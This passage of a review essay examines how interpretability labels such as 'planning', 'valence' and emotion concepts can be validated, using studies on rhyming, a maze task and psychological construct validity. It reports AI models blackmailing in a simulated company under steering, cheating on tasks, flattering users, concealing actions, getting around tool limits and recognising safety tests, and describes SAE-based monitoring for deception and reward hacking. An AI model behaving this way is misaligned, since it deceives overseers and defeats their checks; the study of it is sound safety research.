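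Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To count as planning, a feature had to make some later word more likely. Suppressing it also had to change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later word, and remove the later word from the output. No feature met all these conditions, and the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model wrote that word. Both Gemma and Haiku can find a rhyme for "grab it", so the finished couplet is poor evidence of how a model wrote it.

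Nainani and colleagues also applied their tests to 60 short Python exercises that Gemma had solved. They classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one of the planning cases, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active before the model chose the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and "1" never appeared. They could not classify the other 36. Some interventions produced nonsense, and sometimes the later word was already in the prompt, so the model might have been attending to it there.

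### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use separate terms for what probes and interventions find. A planning-compatible representation is activity that lets a probe predict the coming rhyme much better than activity at other positions does. A causally active planning site is a position where copying in activity from a poem with a different rhyme switches the new line to that rhyme. They looked for both in 14 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

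Probes could read the rhyme at the line break, more clearly in the largest models. But copying activity into the line break redirected the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. In nearly all the other models, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, for example "fright", which these models keep using while they write the second line. The probe may have succeeded at the line break only because the model had copied information about "fright" there, even if no later computation used it.

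A model that looks back at "fright" when it needs a rhyme may be improvising. This makes it harder to accept the much broader conclusion in *What's the plan?* that implicit planning is universal. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activity over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in all the models. But this is much like giving the model a first line with a different ending, and an improvising model would respond in the same way. The same objection applies to the forward planning that Hanna and Ameisen found in couplets, because they too intervened on the sound of a word already in the text.

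Maar and colleagues have better evidence from the words before the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the models supply a new final word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line did make that rhyme more likely. Theme could explain part of this. Words in "-ight" include "night", "light" and "bright", and a line about darkness may well end in one of them whether or not the model had chosen it beforehand.

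Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Strengthening a word's features at the line break mostly made that word the first of the new line and left the rhyme six words later unchanged. In one set of tests, the word came first in 703 of 720 samples. Jacopin also replaced all the activity at the line break, so that the result would not depend on choosing the right features, and the rhyme still hardly changed. The table compares the results of the four studies that intervened at the line break.

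| Study | Models | Intervention at the line break | Effect on the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strengthen the features for a chosen word | 70% of lines ended in that word |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B–32B | Add the average difference between two rhymes | Pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B–70B | Copy one layer's activity from a poem with another rhyme | 63% took the new rhyme at the best layer of Gemma 3 27B; near zero in the others |
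| Jacopin | Open models, 0.6B–2.6B | Copy all layers' activity from a poem with another rhyme | 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, against 4 without the intervention |

The papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. A few models store a rhyme at the line break and use it from there, but most don't. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B is one of the models that don't. Jacopin thinks the negative result limits how far the Haiku finding extends but doesn't refute it. The positive results are also somewhat uncertain. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and they note that information copied into the line break might have an effect that the model's own information there normally doesn't.

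### What a feature stands for and the part it plays

The planning feature for "accountant" is an ordinary "accountant" feature. Hanna and Ameisen write that their planning features "appear to simply represent the planned word", and not only when the model is planning. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues report that the "green" feature they used to change the ends of poems is active on the word "green", including misspellings of it, in a variety of contexts.

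"Accountant" is therefore what the feature stands for, and "planning" is the part it plays in the computation on one input. The following sentences illustrate the difference:

| Text so far | What the feature stands for | The part it plays |
|---|---|---|
| "She rang her accountant" | Accountant | Records a word that the model has just read |
| "Someone who handles financial records is" | Accountant | Helps to select "an" before the noun |
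| "Someone who handles financial records is an" | Accountant | Helps to produce the next word |

The middle column is the same in every row, but only the second row shows planning. In the third row, the model chooses the word as it writes it, which Nainani and colleagues would class as improvisation.

Arithmetic features are similarly flexible, and the same ones can supply either a final answer or an intermediate step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", Lindsey and colleagues found that its features for 4 + 5 had two opposing effects. They pushed the model towards writing "9", as they would if the sum were the whole problem, but they also activated other features that used the 9 in the multiplication, because the context indicated a further step.

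If "planning" were part of what the "accountant" feature stands for, the feature should play a planning role wherever it is active. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features from the article task in the children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. The features kept their meaning in the new setting but mostly lost their role in choosing an article.

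A label in a feature dictionary is a claim about the feature wherever it is active. The label "accountant" can be right in that sense, but "planning" would be wrong wherever the text merely mentions an accountant. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, on a particular input and at a particular token, the feature contributes to a certain later word and to the words that prepare for it. That claim describes a path through the model, and the feature is only one part of that path.

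Searching a dictionary for the label "planning" would therefore probably turn up features for texts about plans, such as schedules and strategy documents. It would miss the "accountant" feature, even on the inputs where the model uses that feature to plan. Better labels wouldn't help, since "accountant" already correctly describes what activates the feature. To find its role in planning, a researcher has to trace the computation on each input, which is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

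A feature could still deserve a process label if it played the same part whatever the subject. A planning feature would have to be active whenever the model had settled on some later word, and the model would have to need it to prepare for that word. The closest example in these studies is the group of features for approaching the end of a line of verse. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. Suppressing them cut the rate of rhyming to below 20% on couplets that the models had previously rhymed. These features therefore play a regular part in rhyming, although "near the end of a line" describes the text rather than a process.

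In other cases, something other than a feature plays the regular part. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads, which are units within the attention modules. Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma 2 9B that accounted for 59–93% of the effect in four couplets. The heads that transfer the rhyme contribute little when a model prepares the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that their models learn to plan task by task, without a single planning mechanism. These findings are limited evidence against a general planning feature, because in most of these studies the researchers searched for features or activity tied to a particular word or sound. They could easily have missed a feature that was active whenever the model planned anything.

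### Could a direct link explain the result?

A sceptic could say that the "accountant" feature has nothing to do with preparing for a noun and simply makes "an" more likely. Let s be the feature's strength and d its direction, and let u(an) and u(a) be the vectors that the model uses to score the two articles. Leaving aside the rescaling that models apply before the last step, the feature directly changes the gap between the two scores by

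s × d · (u(an) − u(a))

If the feature's direction lies closer to u(an) than to u(a), perhaps because "an" and "accountant" often occur together, this number is positive. Some other mechanism could make both articles likely after "someone who handles financial records is", and the feature would then make "an" the more likely of the two. The model would produce the right article without computing which one the noun requires.

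Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the other features at their original values, which leaves only the direct effect. Removing the planning features then hurt performance less, and amplifying them made it worse as often as better. Most of the original effect must therefore have gone through other features, such as those for writing "an".

The direct link may matter more for Chinese measure words. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the noun determines which one is correct. In a test with ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another, and the largest model switched to the expected measure word 52% of the time. When they held the other features fixed, the effects were about half as large but still substantial. They suggest that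 some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a feature for the noun directly raises their probability.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the step between the noun and the article. In three models with about one to three billion parameters, they found a single direction in the tokens' initial vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from other words. They derived it from words whose spelling matches their sound, like "apple" and "banana". It also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", so it tracks sound rather than spelling.

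They then invented tokens that differed only along this direction and put them in Chinese sentences for the models to translate into English. As they moved a token towards the vowel end, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". The models had never seen these tokens, so they could not have memorised an article for them. Kim and Lee also found that a model predicts the coming word before choosing the article, and uses the predicted word's sound to make the choice. The model would then choose "an" before "accountant" because the word begins with a vowel sound, a property that thousands of nouns share. However, the invented words were already in the prompt, so the translation test shows how a model uses a word's sound but not how it chooses the word.

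The model may instead treat "an accountant" as one long word spread over several tokens, so writing "an" is just the start of writing that word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models also plan. Their reply has some force, but "there is 1" is common enough that a model might have learned it as a unit too.

### How far the toy tasks carry

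The best evidence in open models concerns the choice between "a" and "an" one word before a noun, which is about the shortest plan that the definition allows. Success on this task did not carry over to the same kind of agreement in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, as in "el pulpo" (the octopus). Hanna and Ameisen found that no Qwen-3 model achieved a recall above 0.6 on "la", the less common article. Few planning features were active, and intervening on them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the models' poor Spanish is the cause.

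However, planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 models, and the largest the researchers could trace had 14 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only commercial model in these studies, dates from 2024. The results may therefore understate how much planning larger and newer models do. They provide even less evidence about plans with several steps, which Hanna and Ameisen left out because their models do poorly on complex planning tasks.

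The tests also require less than the word "planning" ordinarily means. Hanna and Ameisen first describe planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Their two conditions require only a representation of a later word that helps to produce both that word and a suitable context for it. A model can meet them without comparing alternatives, ordering steps or changing course when something goes wrong. Haiku's couplet comes closest to a comparison, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. Interventions can establish that the "accountant" feature helps to choose "an", but no experiment on the feature can settle whether to call this "planning", because that depends on how much of the word's ordinary meaning the label is meant to carry.

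## The third view: a psychological label needs several kinds of evidence

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before anyone labeled a model's features. An anxiety questionnaire produces a score, but calling that score "anxiety" implies that people who score high will also, for instance, sweat before an exam and seem tense to their friends. Psychologists call a property like anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim that a test measures the construct rather than something correlated with it.

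On the third view, process labels should meet the same standard. A feature's activity and its effect on the output both count as evidence, but neither is enough to justify a label like "planning".

### How psychologists validate an anxiety questionnaire

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain the idea with an invented test. Scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who uses the test only to predict sweating needs no further evidence. Someone who thinks it measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as ambition, since ambitious students might sweat at the news too. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that test X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45), with how much painful electric shocks impair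 the student's thinking (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). Its correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible, which counts against the ambition explanation.

The predictions come from a theory of anxiety, which Cronbach and Meehl describe as a network linking anxiety to things people can observe, such as sweating, and to other constructs. People who disagree about the network will disagree about the test. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the second can conclude that a test measures aggressiveness while the first concludes from the same evidence that it doesn't.

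For a feature labeled "revising an answer", a theory might predict that the feature is more active after mistakes than after correct steps, that the answer the model would give changes where the feature is active, and that the feature is equally active in formal and informal solutions. Researchers can test these predictions without a perfect marker of revision. Cronbach and Meehl draw a comparison with the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings roughly matched how hot things felt. It gave more regular results than touch, so touch stopped being the standard.

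Convergent evidence shows that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that it does not follow other constructs. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, require both, because a score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently had more to do with how children rate each other than with courtesy. An anxiety questionnaire could have the same problem if some people tick "yes" to everything. Comparing a "self-correction" feature with an "uncertainty" feature on the same worked solutions could also mislead, since both might simply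 respond to the thinking-aloud style.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick restates a view published in 1989. Validity belongs to the interpretation of a questionnaire's scores and the actions people base on them, and is not a fixed property of the questionnaire. Evidence that justifies comparing the average anxiety of two groups of students may not justify rejecting a trainee pilot. Messick also says that a measure can be too narrow, like an anxiety questionnaire that asks about physical symptoms but not worry, or can pick up something irrelevant, such as how well people read. A "self-correction" feature could have both faults if it missed corrections outside arithmetic and responded to the word "wait".

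Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computing. They distinguish predictive validity from success on held-out data. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something related to the construct but not part of the measure, as an anxiety questionnaire might predict missed exams. A label's detection score on new passages does not qualify, because it only retests the same relation between text and activity. Jacobs and Wallach also warn against relying on agreement with unvalidated measures. A score for a defendant's risk of reoffending may agree well with other such scores because they all count arrests instead of crimes. Similarly, a feature for revision could agree with a language model's judgements because both depend on the word "wait".

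The table applies the main kinds of evidence to the questionnaire and to a feature.

| Kind of evidence | Anxiety questionnaire | Feature labeled "revising an answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover worry as well as physical symptoms | The feature is active on revisions in algebra, history and code |
| Convergent | Scores agree with friends' ratings | Activity agrees with revisions that people have marked |
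| Discriminant | Scores do not follow ambition or reading ability | Activity does not follow the word "wait" or an informal style |
| Predictive | High scorers miss more exams | Activity after an early mistake predicts a correct final answer |
| Causal | Scores rise when an experimenter makes people anxious | Activity rises when an experimenter plants a mistake, and removing the feature leaves more mistakes uncorrected |
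| Consequences | Decisions based on the scores do not penalise poor readers | People who use the label do not take it as proof that the model checks all its work |

### A good–bad direction in a maze

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to a single direction in a model's activity. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov had reported that reinforcement learning in mazes gives language models directions related to reward, and proposed that models have a "functional welfare axis". Li and colleagues tested the more specific interpretation that a direction separating good outcomes from bad ones measures valence, or how good or bad the outcome is.

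In their experiment, a model moves through a text maze of 11 × 11 tiles for fifteen turns, choosing north, east, south or west. One kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. At a fixed turn in each layout, a wind carries the model onto one of these tiles, whichever direction it chooses. In half of the runs, the environment announces three steps ahead which kind of tile the model will land on. In the other half, the wind comes without warning. Because the model can't avoid the wind, the announcement changes the model's information but not the event.

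In the main comparisons, the environment then reports the score change in both kinds of run, either as a number (+15 or −15) or in a sentence (the wind added or subtracted fifteen points). When the researchers asked whether the score had gone up or down, every model always answered correctly.

To find the direction, the researchers subtracted the average activity after bad outcomes from the average after good ones. They did not use an SAE, but their method raises the same problem of what the direction measures. For the comparisons with a score report, they fitted the direction on 100 maze layouts and tested it on 200 others. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-oss-20B, plus a copy of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained on mazes with reinforcement learning. They scored the direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good outcome gives a higher reading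 than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing scores 0.5.

**Convergent evidence.** If the direction measures valence, the wording of the report should not matter. Li and colleagues measured this with the retained excess, which is the share of the direction's advantage over guessing that survives a change:

retained excess = (AUROC after the change − 0.5) / (AUROC without the change − 0.5)

In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on numerical reports scored 0.670 on other numerical reports and 0.648 on sentences. The retained excess is (0.648 − 0.5) / (0.670 − 0.5), or about 0.87. The other models retained at least as much, although Gemma's figure means little because its direction was barely better than guessing even on numerical reports. A direction fitted on sentences transferred less well to numerical reports, with a retained excess of 0.69 in Qwen3-4B.

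**Discriminant evidence.** If the direction measures only the valence of what happened, the announcement should not affect its score either. But in Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on announced runs scored 0.830 on other announced runs and only 0.580 on unannounced ones, with the same numerical report in both. The direction therefore retained about 0.24 of its excess over 0.5, calculated as (0.580 − 0.5) / (0.830 − 0.5). For the other three original models, this fraction was between 0.30 and 0.55. When the report was a sentence, the loss was smaller in some models, and the fraction for GPT-oss-20B was 0.71.

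Part of the drop occurs because outcomes are harder to read in unannounced runs with any direction. Even a direction fitted on unannounced runs scored only 0.670 there. This difficulty also counts against the interpretation, which predicts the same readings whenever the outcome is the same.

The researchers also edited transcripts of announced runs that had no score report. In one pair of runs, the reading was 16.51 higher after the good outcome than after the bad one. Swapping the two announcements changed the difference to −5.09, while swapping the sentences about where the wind had carried the model changed it only to 14.92. This is weaker evidence for an effect of history, because the sentences about the landing place gave only coordinates and the announcement was the model's main source of information about the outcome. A direction that measured how good or bad the outcome was, as far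 as the model could tell, would have responded in much the same way.

**Evidence from the theory's other predictions.** A reward one turn away is usually worth more than one three turns away, so the readings for good and bad prospects should move apart as the wind approaches. They did in both Qwen models and GPT-oss-20B, but in Gemma they moved closer together. The direction should also help predict the rewards still to come in a run. In the four original models, it contributed less than 4% of the variation that the researchers could predict, and they had decided in advance that 10% would count as substantial.

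**Causal evidence.** In runs without an announcement, the researchers shifted Qwen3-4B's activity along the direction as far as a bad announcement normally does. This changed 3.8% of its moves, whereas shifts of the same size along eight random directions each changed at most 1%. By comparison, a real bad announcement changed about 41% of the moves before the wind, and a good one about 24%.

They then removed the direction from announced runs. A run with a good announcement and its twin with a bad one differed on 0.313 of their moves without the removal and 0.303 with it. Steering had shown that the direction could influence the model's moves, but the announcement's effect on those moves hardly depended on that direction. The removal covered only the current token at one layer, so the model may have recovered the information from earlier tokens. Removing similar directions at three layers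 also made little difference.

Reinforcement learning changed some of these results much more than others:

| Measure in Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Retained excess when the wording changes | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Retained excess when the history changes | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Contribution to predicting future rewards | 3.7% | 30.1% |
| Moves changed by steering | 3.8% | 1.0% |
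| Reduction in the announcement's effect after removal at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |

After training, the direction was much more closely related to future rewards, but its readings still varied with the history. Removing the direction affected the model's moves more than before, while steering affected them less, perhaps because the trained model chose its moves more predictably and slight steering rarely altered them. Steering alone would have suggested that the direction had become less important. These figures come from one training run, which raised the direction's contribution to predicting future rewards to 37.6% in runs without a score report. In a second training run with different settings, the contribution was only 8.8%, also measured without a score report.

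### The result depends on a theory of valence

Li and colleagues conclude that the direction is related to value but does not measure a valence that depends only on the outcome. They leave open whether valence also depends on expectations, as many theories of emotion hold. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes one family of these theories, appraisal theory, in which a person's emotion depends on how they evaluate an event, for example as new or as controllable. The same event can therefore frighten one person and excite another. An unannounced gain of 15 points may likewise differ in valence from one announced three turns earlier. If so, a direction that measures valence should give different readings for the two gains, and the drop from 0.830 to 0.580 would support labelling the direction as valence.

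Saying that expectations matter is not enough, though, because different versions of the theory make different predictions. In the simplest version, valence is the points received minus the points expected. An announced gain or loss of 15 points then has a valence of 0, while an unannounced gain has a valence of about 15 and an unannounced loss about −15. Good and bad outcomes should therefore be harder to distinguish after an announcement. Li and colleagues found the opposite, with an AUROC of 0.830 in announced runs and 0.670 in unannounced ones. A version in which the anticipation lingers after the event might fit better.

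Cronbach and Meehl list three ways to interpret a failed prediction. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly. Anyone who revises the theory of valence after seeing the maze results has redefined the construct and, by Cronbach and Meehl's rules, needs new data to support the revised version. A new experiment could provide this data by making some announcements false. Before running it, supporters of an expectation-based theory could predict how the readings should change as the announcements become less reliable.

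### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to defend a much larger set of labels. In 2026, they reported directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts, such as "desperate" and "calm". They derived each direction from Claude-written stories that depicted the emotion (Peiris, 2026, *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*).

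The convergent evidence is that the emotion directions are active where the emotion fits the context, whether the situation is a fictional character's, a user's or the model's own. The directions also fit theory, since they are arranged roughly as psychologists arrange human emotions, by pleasantness and intensity. The causal evidence comes from steering. Goldenberg and Gross report that strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, and that steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. The predictive evidence is that the directions predicted misbehaviour such as flattering users.

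The discriminant evidence is weaker. A story about a desperate person usually describes a desperate situation, so a direction derived from such stories could represent running out of options rather than an emotion. Peiris argues that most of the published results fit both readings. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" direction, Claude cheated more often on tasks, but its writing showed no desperation. Suppressing "calm" also increased cheating, but made the writing sound agitated. Peiris takes the first result as evidence that desperation was not the cause of the cheating. This argument isn't decisive, since a desperate person can stay composed.

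Peiris suggests a better test, using episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, concealed what it was doing. Anthropic reported that SAE features for concealment were active in these episodes but did not report readings for the emotion directions. If those readings did not change during the episodes, the emotion directions would be missing something important about the misbehaviour. Anthropic has already found that positive emotion directions made the same model's destructive actions more frequent, so distress can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

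Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on how people behave under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. In their view, an emotion has to reorganise how a system processes information, as fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no evidence of this in Claude. They also argue that human emotions lack consistent patterns in the brain, so a consistent direction for fear in Claude looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means than an emotion.

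That second argument depends on a disputed theory. A psychologist who thinks that each emotion has its own pattern in the brain would count the same consistency as support. The point about reorganisation is easier to test. For example, researchers could steer a model towards fear and measure whether its attention modules take more information from the threatening parts of the text. For now, the evidence supports the label "represents the concept of desperation" better than "is in a state like desperation", especially because the same direction is active when the desperate person is a character in a story.

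### Do human constructs apply to models?

One objection to the third view is that a network of predictions about people may not apply to a language model at all. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that human anxiety presupposes a self that persists over time and a body that threats can harm, and that nobody has established either for current models. A model that agrees with "I worry about the future" may only be repeating a common association between words. Some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Lin proposes developing "computational analogs", which keep a construct's role in a theory but allow a different mechanism.

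Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, would start from the human network and change it wherever models differ. This is because people who read that a model "reasons" will expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well. In people, for instance, reasoning ability goes with good working memory. If this link did not hold in models, researchers could keep the word "reasoning", but they would need to warn readers that it does not imply good working memory.

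The objection is also more serious for some labels than for others. "Revising an answer" does not require a self or a body, and researchers can compare the answers a model would give before and after the supposed revision. "Anxiety" loses far more of its meaning when applied to a model. In either case, researchers have to test the predictions to find out which ones carry over. In the maze, for example, the directions responded to the outcome across different wordings, as valence should, but the history also affected the readings.

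### The cost of validation

The standard also seems to require too much work. Li and colleagues needed a purpose-built maze, hundreds of layouts and several kinds of intervention to study one direction, while a large SAE can have millions of features. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that such work can take a lot of time. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even among psychologists, few follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

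However, weak claims need less evidence than strong ones. Lin thinks accuracy and reliability may be enough if a researcher only uses a model to classify text, but not if the researcher claims that the model simulates anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl similarly allow people to use an unvalidated test for suggestions, which other evidence then has to confirm. Most labels in a feature dictionary can remain suggestions, but researchers need stronger evidence for the few they use to draw conclusions about what a model is doing, such as that it recognises safety tests. Even these labels don't need every kind of evidence in the table. Messick does not insist on any single kind, as long as convergent and discriminant evidence supports the interpretation.

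Evidence for some labels can also support others. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a questionnaire that scores people's interest in many occupations. They would have some confidence in its thirty-first score if thirty others predicted people's careers as its theory says. But validating the engineering score alone would not show much about the art score, because interest in art may settle later in life. Similarly, thirty validated process labels from one labeling method would give some support to that method's next process label, but thirty validated content labels, such as "Arabic script", would give it much less.

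Some tests are easier to run on models than on people. Freiesleben notes that psychologists find it difficult to test the same participants on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily give the same model more tasks. They can also replay a run with one sentence changed, as Li and colleagues did. But being able to run tests easily does not reduce the work of deciding what a theory of planning or valence predicts, or of writing the texts that separate the construct from its rivals.

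## The fourth view: a label is a working name that several tools should support

Researchers who audit a model before its release cannot validate every label as thoroughly as the third view requires. They have far more transcripts than people can read, and they need to find the few in which the model did something worrying. On the fourth view, a label such as "deception" is good enough for this work if it leads a reviewer to transcripts worth reading; researchers should keep the name as long as other tools support it, and otherwise revise or drop it.

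### The case for inexact labels

Google DeepMind's interpretability team defended this general attitude in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It proposed judging methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that stand in for a goal involving future models.

The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model.

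A label can be useful even when it is usually wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain deception, and 30 of these are among the 1,000 transcripts on which a "deception" feature is most active. The label is wrong for 97% of the flagged transcripts. But a reviewer who reads all 1,000 will find 30 cases, compared with about one in 1,000 random transcripts. The other 70 cases remain among the 99,000 transcripts that nobody read, so the label helps to find deception but cannot show that deception is absent.

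The DeepMind team is less enthusiastic about using SAEs for this purpose. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but when researchers already know what they want to find, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose. It also warns against trusting a proxy task too much. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

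### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used SAE labels to search transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives the steps:

1. The researchers chose concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). An automated system built pairs of contrasting texts, which the researchers used to identify SAE features for these concepts. They added other features that they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
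2. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest activity that each feature reached anywhere in a transcript. If this maximum fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, they flagged the transcript.
3. A system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it.
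4. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

A flag is weak evidence on its own. If the training transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature will flag about 1% of them even if the model never misbehaves. Fifty independent features would together flag about 40% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Long transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because each feature's maximum is taken over more tokens.

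The third step uses the transcript to distinguish performing a process from reading about it. A feature that only responded to text about deception could therefore work well in this pipeline, because Claude and the human reviewers decide afterwards whether the model was deceiving anyone. This review also makes the published examples poor evidence for the labels, which they fit partly because the researchers had removed the clusters that didn't. Anthropic's account of the pipeline doesn't give the share of clusters removed, which would show how often a label misled. Another check would be to mix in transcripts flagged by randomly chosen features and see whether reviewers who don't know which are which find fewer problems in them.

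In two of the published episodes, a reviewer who has read the transcript hardly needs the label. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model looked for information about how its work would be scored. In the other, features for stealth and for bypassing security were active while the model got around the limits of its tools.

### "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing"

The label matters more in a third episode. The model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug in the training environment, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered doing this, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic counted the result as a valid solution but worried that training on it might teach the model to ignore an implied restriction "which the model internally represents as morally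 ...", and that this could lead to misbehaviour elsewhere.

At least four weaker readings are possible. The model may have registered that it was breaking a rule without representing this as morally wrong. The feature may respond to the destruction of data, whether or not anyone minds. The model may have been anticipating an angry user, in which case the feature would reflect guilt expressed in an apology it might have to write later. Or the feature may have responded to hesitant phrases in the model's reasoning about the workaround that are common in confessions.

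Changing the episode would help separate these readings. If the researchers supplied the deletion tool and the user explicitly approved the deletion, a feature for destroying data should still be active, but one for wrongdoing should not. A forbidden workaround that destroyed nothing should activate only a feature for wrongdoing. Rewriting the model's reasoning in flat, technical language would test whether the wording matters. Having the model read a log in which another program emptied the files would test whether the feature is specific to the model's own conduct.

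Any of the readings would have led a reviewer to this transcript, and therefore to the missing tool. But the concern about training depends on Anthropic's reading. If the feature only tracked the loss of data, its activity isn't evidence that the model regarded its solution as wrong.

### Turning activity into words

An SAE label summarises many passages that activate a feature. An activation verbalizer instead describes the model's activity at a single token. Anthropic used one in the Mythos Preview audit. A month later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described the training method.

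A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. Let h be that model's activity at one token and one layer. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text z, usually four or five short descriptions. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, without seeing h, and outputs a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

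‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns to predict h from the text, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward when the prediction is closer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the model's average activity. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6–0.8.

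This objective doesn't require z to be true, or even to be in English. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of texts. Claude writes these summaries, and is prompted to say what a language model "must be thinking about" where the text stops. The researchers also penalise the verbalizer for drifting from the style it learned at this stage. In early experiments without this preparation, some verbalizers wrote garbled text even as their accuracy rose.

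The method can reproduce a known result. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activity. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activity with the vector for the edited explanation, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

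### What accurate reconstruction shows

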